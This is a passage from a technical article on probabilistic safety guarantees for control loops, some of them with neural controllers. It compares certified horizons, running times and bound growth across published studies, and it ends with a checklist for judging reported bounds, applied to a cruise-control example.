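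As with truncated noise, any disturbance that violates the growth condition counts as a failure, even if it is harmless. But this raises the failure-probability bound only for the K steps before the loop enters the invariant set.

For the system in the plane, Wu and colleagues use a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 coefficients, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, which together require 1,528 samples. From the point (0.45, 0), K is 2, so the loop stays safe forever with probability at least 0.97², or 94%. An earlier method from the same group gives a lower bound of 0.97^T over T steps, which falls below 5% at 100 steps. Starting points further out have a larger K, which weakens the guarantee to 86% for K = 5 and 63% for K = 15.

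The experiments cover nine polynomial systems, none with a neural controller. The table shows what share of the safe set each kind of guarantee covers for six of these systems, averaged over three sets of random samples.

| System | State dimension | Robust invariant set | Safe forever with probability ≥ 0.8 | Safe forever with probability ≥ 0.5 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the plane | 2 | 10% | 43% | 74% | 247 |
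| Predator and prey | 2 | 67% | 89% | 92% | 621 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 2 | 30% | 57% | 64% | 975 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 65% | 89% | 90% | 98 |
| Optical cavity | 4 | 64% | 97% | 99% | 73 |
| Six-variable system | 6 | 6.5% | 19% | 73% | 519 |

In all nine systems, the region where safety is guaranteed with probability at least 0.8 is larger than the region certified by either of two methods based on the worst disturbance. The invariant set doesn't have to be the largest possible. For the predator-prey system, one run with a set covering 66% of the safe states certified 94% of them at some probability. Another run, with a set covering only 12%, certified 89%.

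Wu and colleagues also simulated the predator-prey system from 100,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps from each. The observed safety rate was above the certified lower bound for every starting state. Because the bounds apply for all time, 1,000-step simulations can reveal a bound that is too high but can't rule out later failures.

For the point in the plane, setting ε = 0.03 limits the guarantee for any start outside the invariant disc to 97%, although the true probability of ever failing is around one in ten million or less. Raising the limit to 99.9% would take about 46,000 samples, and each sample adds a constraint to the optimisation. Going from 306 samples to 1,528 already raised the computing time from 21 to 179 seconds.

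A more flexible function doesn't necessarily help. Raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 6 at ε = 0.15 increased the time from 21 to 152 seconds and gave almost identical results. Degree 8 certified larger regions but took about 17 minutes. Higher-degree polynomials have more coefficients and so need more samples, which partly offsets the benefit.

The confidence level is a separate source of error. With δ = 0.001, up to one in a thousand sets of samples may produce a false guarantee, however long the system runs. Generating several certificates from the same samples and choosing the best could increase this risk, so Wu and colleagues choose γ using a separate set of samples.

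### What truncated noise can guarantee

All these experiments use bounded disturbances. If the real noise is Gaussian, an engineer can truncate it and certify the resulting model for all time. For instance, the scalar loop never fails when its noise is cut off at 0.5. But disturbances in the original loop exceed 0.5 about once every 81 steps, and over an infinite horizon at least one will do so with probability 1. A guarantee that holds "provided the noise stays within 0.5" therefore gives no information about the probability of staying safe forever under Gaussian noise.

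Truncation can still give a useful guarantee over a finite horizon. Suppose the truncated loop ever fails with probability at most q, and each real disturbance falls outside the cut with probability p. The real loop then fails within T steps with probability at most

q + pT.

For the scalar loop, q is 0 and p is 0.0124, which gives the earlier union bound for truncated noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2, p would fall to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound would stay below 1% for about 17,000 steps. At a standard deviation of 0.05, it would stay below 1% for more than 10²⁰ steps, which is still a finite horizon but far longer than the life of any machine.

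Where the noise is cut off can matter more than which method is used. In the six-variable system, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the range extends to 1, or 50 standard deviations. The invariant set must withstand disturbances of that size, so it covers only 6.5% of the safe set. If the range ended at 0.4, or 20 standard deviations, the whole safe set would be robustly invariant. With Gaussian noise, p would then be below 10⁻⁸⁸, and the extra term pT would be negligible over any realistic horizon.

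This shortcut requires knowing the tails of the disturbance distribution, which a few thousand samples can't provide. In the predator-prey experiment, the disturbances follow a truncated Student's t-distribution, whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's. The cutoff is almost 17 times the scale parameter, but without truncation about one disturbance in 70,000 would still fall outside it, or roughly one every two hours at ten steps a second.

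The guarantee for all time applies to the real system if a physical limit, such as a mechanical stop on an actuator, enforces the cut. If the cut is only the largest disturbance seen in testing, a larger one may occur later. A report should therefore include the source of the cut and, when the noise can exceed it, the value of p, so that readers can calculate the bound for their own horizon.

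## Why reported horizons are short

Few published tests on neural control loops give a guarantee for all time. Most cover between 6 and 50 steps. Some of the shortest horizons are in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), which covers 7 steps, and *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022), which covers 6 to 20.

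The table lists twelve tests, newest first. Each tested loop either has a neural controller or is a neural network that imitates a machine. A dash marks a missing value.

| Study | Loop | Method | State dimension | Source of randomness | Steps | Certified safety probability | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | Pole on a cart | Conformal prediction | 4 | Unknown, sampled | 50 | At most 0.83 | – |
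| Adams and colleagues (2025) | Neural pendulum | Gaussian mixtures | – | Gaussian | 20 | None, only a distance error of 0.355 | – |
| UniQQ (2024) | Pole on a cart | Neural barrier certificate | 4 | Uniform sensor error | No limit | Depends on start and noise | 39 |
| Mazouz and colleagues (2022) | Pendulum, one hidden layer | Polynomial barrier certificate | 2 | Gaussian | Not stated | 0.995 | 0.1 |
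| Mazouz and colleagues (2022) | Husky wheeled robot, one hidden layer | Polynomial barrier certificate | 4 | Gaussian | Not stated | 0.539 | 346 |
| Bacci and Parker (2022) | Bouncing ball, narrow range of starts | Interval abstraction | 2 | Controller's choice of action | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Bacci and Parker (2022) | Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | Interval abstraction | 2 | Controller's choice of action | 20 | 1 | 33 |
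| Bacci and Parker (2022) | Cruise control | Interval abstraction | 4 | Controller's choice of action | 7 | 0.969 | 152 |
| Bacci and Parker (2022) | Pendulum | Interval abstraction | 2 | Controller's choice of action | 6 | 0.943 | 69 |
| Sun and colleagues (2021) | Robot with laser sensor | Recursion over cells | – | Gaussian | 9 | Bounds each step separately | – |
| Bacci and Parker (2020) | Pendulum | Finite abstraction | 2 | Actions that repeat by mistake | 7 | Depends on start, 1 for some | 50 |
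| Bacci and Parker (2020) | Pole on a cart | Finite abstraction | 4 | Actions that repeat by mistake | 7 | Depends on start, near 1 for many | 30 |

Several of these horizons last less than a second. The pendulum and cart in the 2020 study come from Gym, OpenAI's public collection of control problems, where the default time step is 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.02 for the cart. If Bacci and Parker kept these defaults, seven steps cover 0.35 seconds for the pendulum and 0.14 for the cart.

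Short horizons also occur without a neural controller, as in the ten-step tests by Mathiesen and colleagues.

### Running time

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* cites the 2020 study as an example of verification that takes up to 50 minutes for seven steps. The study itself reports this figure for the pendulum and about 30 minutes for the cart.

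In that study, the network picks one of a few fixed actions at each step, and with probability 0.2 a fault makes the action run twice. The program starts with boxes that cover the possible starting states and repeats three steps:

1. Bound the network's output over a box, and keep halving the box until the network chooses the same action everywhere in each piece, or the pieces reach a size limit.
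2. For each piece, compute a box containing every state the system could reach if the action runs once, and another for when it runs twice.
3. Count any new box that touches the failure region as failed, and continue with the others.

After seven rounds, the backward recursion runs over all the boxes, using the most dangerous piece of each. The result bounds the probability of failing at least once within the horizon. To tighten this bound, the program splits the starting boxes with the highest bounds and repeats the analysis for them.

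Each step here creates new boxes, whereas a fixed grid reuses the same cells over a longer horizon. The pendulum's abstraction reaches about 160,000 states after seven steps. If it started as a single box and grew at a constant rate, it would have grown about 5.4 times larger with each step. At that rate, an eighth step would raise the running time to more than four hours, and ten steps would take over five days.

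In this case, the computation required depends less on the number of state variables than on how often the program has to split boxes because the network's choice of action changes within them. The cart has four state variables and the pendulum has two, but the cart's abstraction reaches only about 75,000 states.

In the 2022 study, the controller is random because the network gives each action a probability. The program divides each region until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold within any piece. It then records the lowest and highest probabilities, as in an interval Markov chain. Bacci and Parker say that the reported horizons are typically the longest they could check within three hours, and that most of the time goes into building the abstraction. One version of the cruise-control test took 176 of the 180 minutes allowed.

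Running time is therefore a well-supported explanation for the six- and seven-step horizons in these two studies. It doesn't explain why the bouncing-ball test with a narrow range of starting states stops at 20 steps, because that test took only a minute.

Computation time also doesn't explain the short horizons reported for barrier certificates, because extending the horizon doesn't make a certificate slower to check. UniQQ, for example, took 39 minutes to compute a lower bound on the probability that the cart stays safe for all time.

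### Regions that grow too large

The 2022 study also shows how much the bound depends on the shape of the regions. Boxes are the simplest shape, but octagons can fit a slanted set of states more closely. To save time, the program can merge a region into an earlier one that contains it. This makes the abstraction smaller, but the larger region may include more dangerous states. The table shows the effect of both choices, with the same threshold for all versions of each loop.

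| Loop and horizon | Shape | Merging | States in the abstraction | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps, wide starts | Boxes | Yes | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
| Ball, 20 steps, wide starts | Boxes | No | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 |
| Ball, 20 steps, wide starts | Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Ball, 20 steps, wide starts | Octagons | No | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Boxes | Yes | 10,702 | 8.4% | 85 |
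| Cruise control, 7 steps | Boxes | No | 24,184 | 4.0% | 176 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | Yes | 6,394 | 7.8% | 60 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Octagons | No | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |

The octagons prove that the ball cannot fail within 20 steps, so the 63% bound from merged boxes is due entirely to error in the method. Bacci and Parker attribute this error to large boxes that eventually overlap the unsafe region. More flexible shapes don't always give better bounds. In their cruise-control test, general polyhedra with sides chosen to match the controller's decision boundaries gave a bound of 47% with merging.

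The scalar loop shows how such errors compound. If a program analyses the system and the controller separately, it multiplies the width of a box by 1.3 at each step instead of halving it. Even without noise, a box of width 0.01 grows to 0.063 after seven steps and 1.9 after 20, which is almost the whole safe set. Splitting the boxes again keeps them small but increases their number.

Running time and region growth are closely linked because, with a fixed amount of computing time, a program can follow many small regions for a few steps or fewer large ones for longer. The results cover each control loop at only one horizon, so they don't show whether running time or region growth would limit the horizon first on a faster computer.

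The bouncing ball also shows that a failure bound of zero may reveal little about the controller. The network's output is a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability in every state. So if the failure probability is exactly zero, no sequence of 20 actions can make the ball fail. A controller that chose actions at random would also have a failure probability of zero, so distinguishing a good controller from a bad one would require a longer horizon.

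### Bounds that reach 1

Some bounds become vacuous so quickly that a longer horizon would be useless. For example, the Husky result has a certified safety probability of 0.539, so its failure bound is 0.461. The reported β accounts for 0.347 of this, leaving 0.114 for η, the certificate's largest value among the starting states.

The horizon is unstated, so this β could be the rise in one step or the total over N steps. Either way, the bound becomes vacuous at about 2.6 times the reported horizon ((1 − 0.114)/0.347 ≈ 2.6).

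The robot's step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a one-step certificate would become vacuous at 0.3 seconds. The verified region extends two metres ahead of the start and allows speeds up to 0.5 metres per second, so driving to its far end takes at least four seconds, or 40 steps. N would have to be at least 16 for the bound to stay non-vacuous for 40 steps.

By contrast, β for the one-layer pendulum in the same study is 0.005 and accounts for almost all of the failure bound, so the bound lasts for about 200 times the reported horizon. Barrier certificates therefore do not always give bounds as short-lived as the Husky bound.

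A rising bound is also a poor explanation for why the pendulum's horizon in the 2022 study is only six steps. The failure bound over those steps is 5.7%, an average of just under 1% per step. At that rate, it would take about 105 steps to reach 100%, so running time is more likely to have limited the horizon.

A longer horizon would also weaken the already loose result for the neural pendulum with Gaussian mixtures, because its distance error was still growing at step 20.

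### Noise, episode length and choice of horizon

Additive Gaussian noise explains why a guarantee on a bounded safe set needs a finite horizon, but it does not explain why the horizon is only ten steps. The scalar loop has such noise, and its failure probability takes about 46,800 steps to reach one half.

The first table also gives little support to this explanation. The 2020 and 2022 studies have some of the shortest horizons, even though each step in their loops has only a few possible outcomes. Such loops may still fail eventually. The bouncing ball loses 10% of its energy at each bounce, and the controller always has some chance of doing nothing. If the ball's energy stays within a fixed limit, then with probability 1 the controller will eventually do nothing for long enough that the ball stops bouncing.

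Episode length doesn't explain the short horizons either. Bacci and Parker trained their 2020 controllers in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a seven-step guarantee covers less than 1% of the longest episodes. Mazouz and colleagues plot simulated runs of 100 steps for their pendulum and cart.

Researchers may also choose horizons at which their bounds look good. This is hard to test because most of the studies report one horizon per loop. Bacci and Parker give running time as their reason, and the 176-minute test supports this. Mazouz and colleagues publish several results with a certified safety probability of zero, so they did not report only favorable results. The results from Mathiesen and colleagues don't show whether ten steps was a convenient round number or the longest horizon that gave good bounds. Reporting the same certificate at 10, 100 and 1,000 steps would help settle this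 and take almost no extra computation.

### How to judge a reported bound

A reader can check most reported bounds in seven steps.

1. Convert the horizon to seconds and compare it with how long the machine has to run.
2. Check whether the bound covers the whole horizon or each step separately. "With probability 0.99, the state is safe at every step" covers the whole horizon. "At every step, the state is safe with probability 0.99" limits only the marginal violation probability, so the bounds for all the steps have to be added up.
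3. Find the slope. For a barrier certificate, this is β. If the report gives bounds at two horizons, divide their difference by the number of steps between them. If it gives only one failure bound p at horizon T, the slope of a linear bound is at most p/T.
4. Calculate when the bound reaches 1. For a barrier certificate this is (1 − η)/β steps. With only one linear bound p at horizon T, it happens no earlier than step T/p. A bound from an interval chain never exceeds 1 and need not be linear, so it has to be computed again at a longer horizon.
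5. Simulate the loop at the reported horizon and at a much longer one, including the most dangerous permitted starts. If the bound is too high by a similar factor at both horizons, its slope is too steep but its error isn't compounding. If the factor grows, the error is compounding. A simulated failure rate clearly above the bound means that the proof or the model is wrong.
6. Check how large the disturbances can be. With additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, no useful guarantee for all time exists. If the noise has a limit, look for what enforces it.
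7. If the bound relies on samples, check whether each step uses up part of the allowed failure probability. In that case, a longer horizon needs more data, wider margins or both.

Checking a small failure probability by simulation takes many runs. If none of n runs fails, the true probability could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For the scalar loop at ten steps, the true probability is 0.012%, so about 25,000 runs would produce three failures on average.

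### Applying the checks to cruise control

The best cruise-control bound in the 2022 study is 3.1% over seven steps. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The controlled car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it, at 26 to 32 metres per second, and at each step it either accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It fails if it passes the car in front.

The distances and speeds limit how much time seven steps can cover. In the most dangerous starting state, the gap is 3 metres and the controlled car is 4 metres per second faster. Even if it brakes at every step, it closes the gap after about 0.84 seconds, so any valid bound for a longer time must be 100%. The seven-step bound is 3.1%, so seven steps must cover less than about 0.84 seconds. Each step therefore lasts at most about 0.12 seconds.

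The bound is an upper limit on the probability that a collision occurs at some point in the seven-step horizon. It rises by an average of 0.44 percentage points per step. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% after about 226 steps.

The true failure probability rises much faster. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car in the most dangerous start collides by step 7 only if it accelerates at almost every step. By step 9, a collision is certain, whatever the controller does, so the failure probability from this start rises from at most 3.1% to 100% in two steps. A faster computer could extend the horizon, but the bound for this range of starts would immediately become vacuous.

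The best possible controller can be worked out by hand. With it, a car travelling c metres per second faster than the one in front needs c²/2 metres to lose its extra speed. If the gap is smaller, a collision is unavoidable, and this is true of about 8.5% of the permitted combinations of gap and speed. Simulations of a few seconds from randomly chosen starts would therefore show a failure rate of at least about 8.5% with any controller, while simulations of only seven steps could show almost no failures.

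The only randomness in this loop is the choice between two accelerations. Sampling error also adds nothing to the failure-probability bound, because the program samples 1,000 states only to decide where to split a region. It computes the final range of action probabilities by exact optimisation over the whole region.

The bound is therefore useful for at most the first 0.84 seconds. A longer guarantee needs a narrower range of starting conditions. If the controlled car were never more than 4 metres per second faster than the car ahead and always started more than 8 metres behind it, braking could prevent every collision, and a longer test would measure how reliably the controller brakes.
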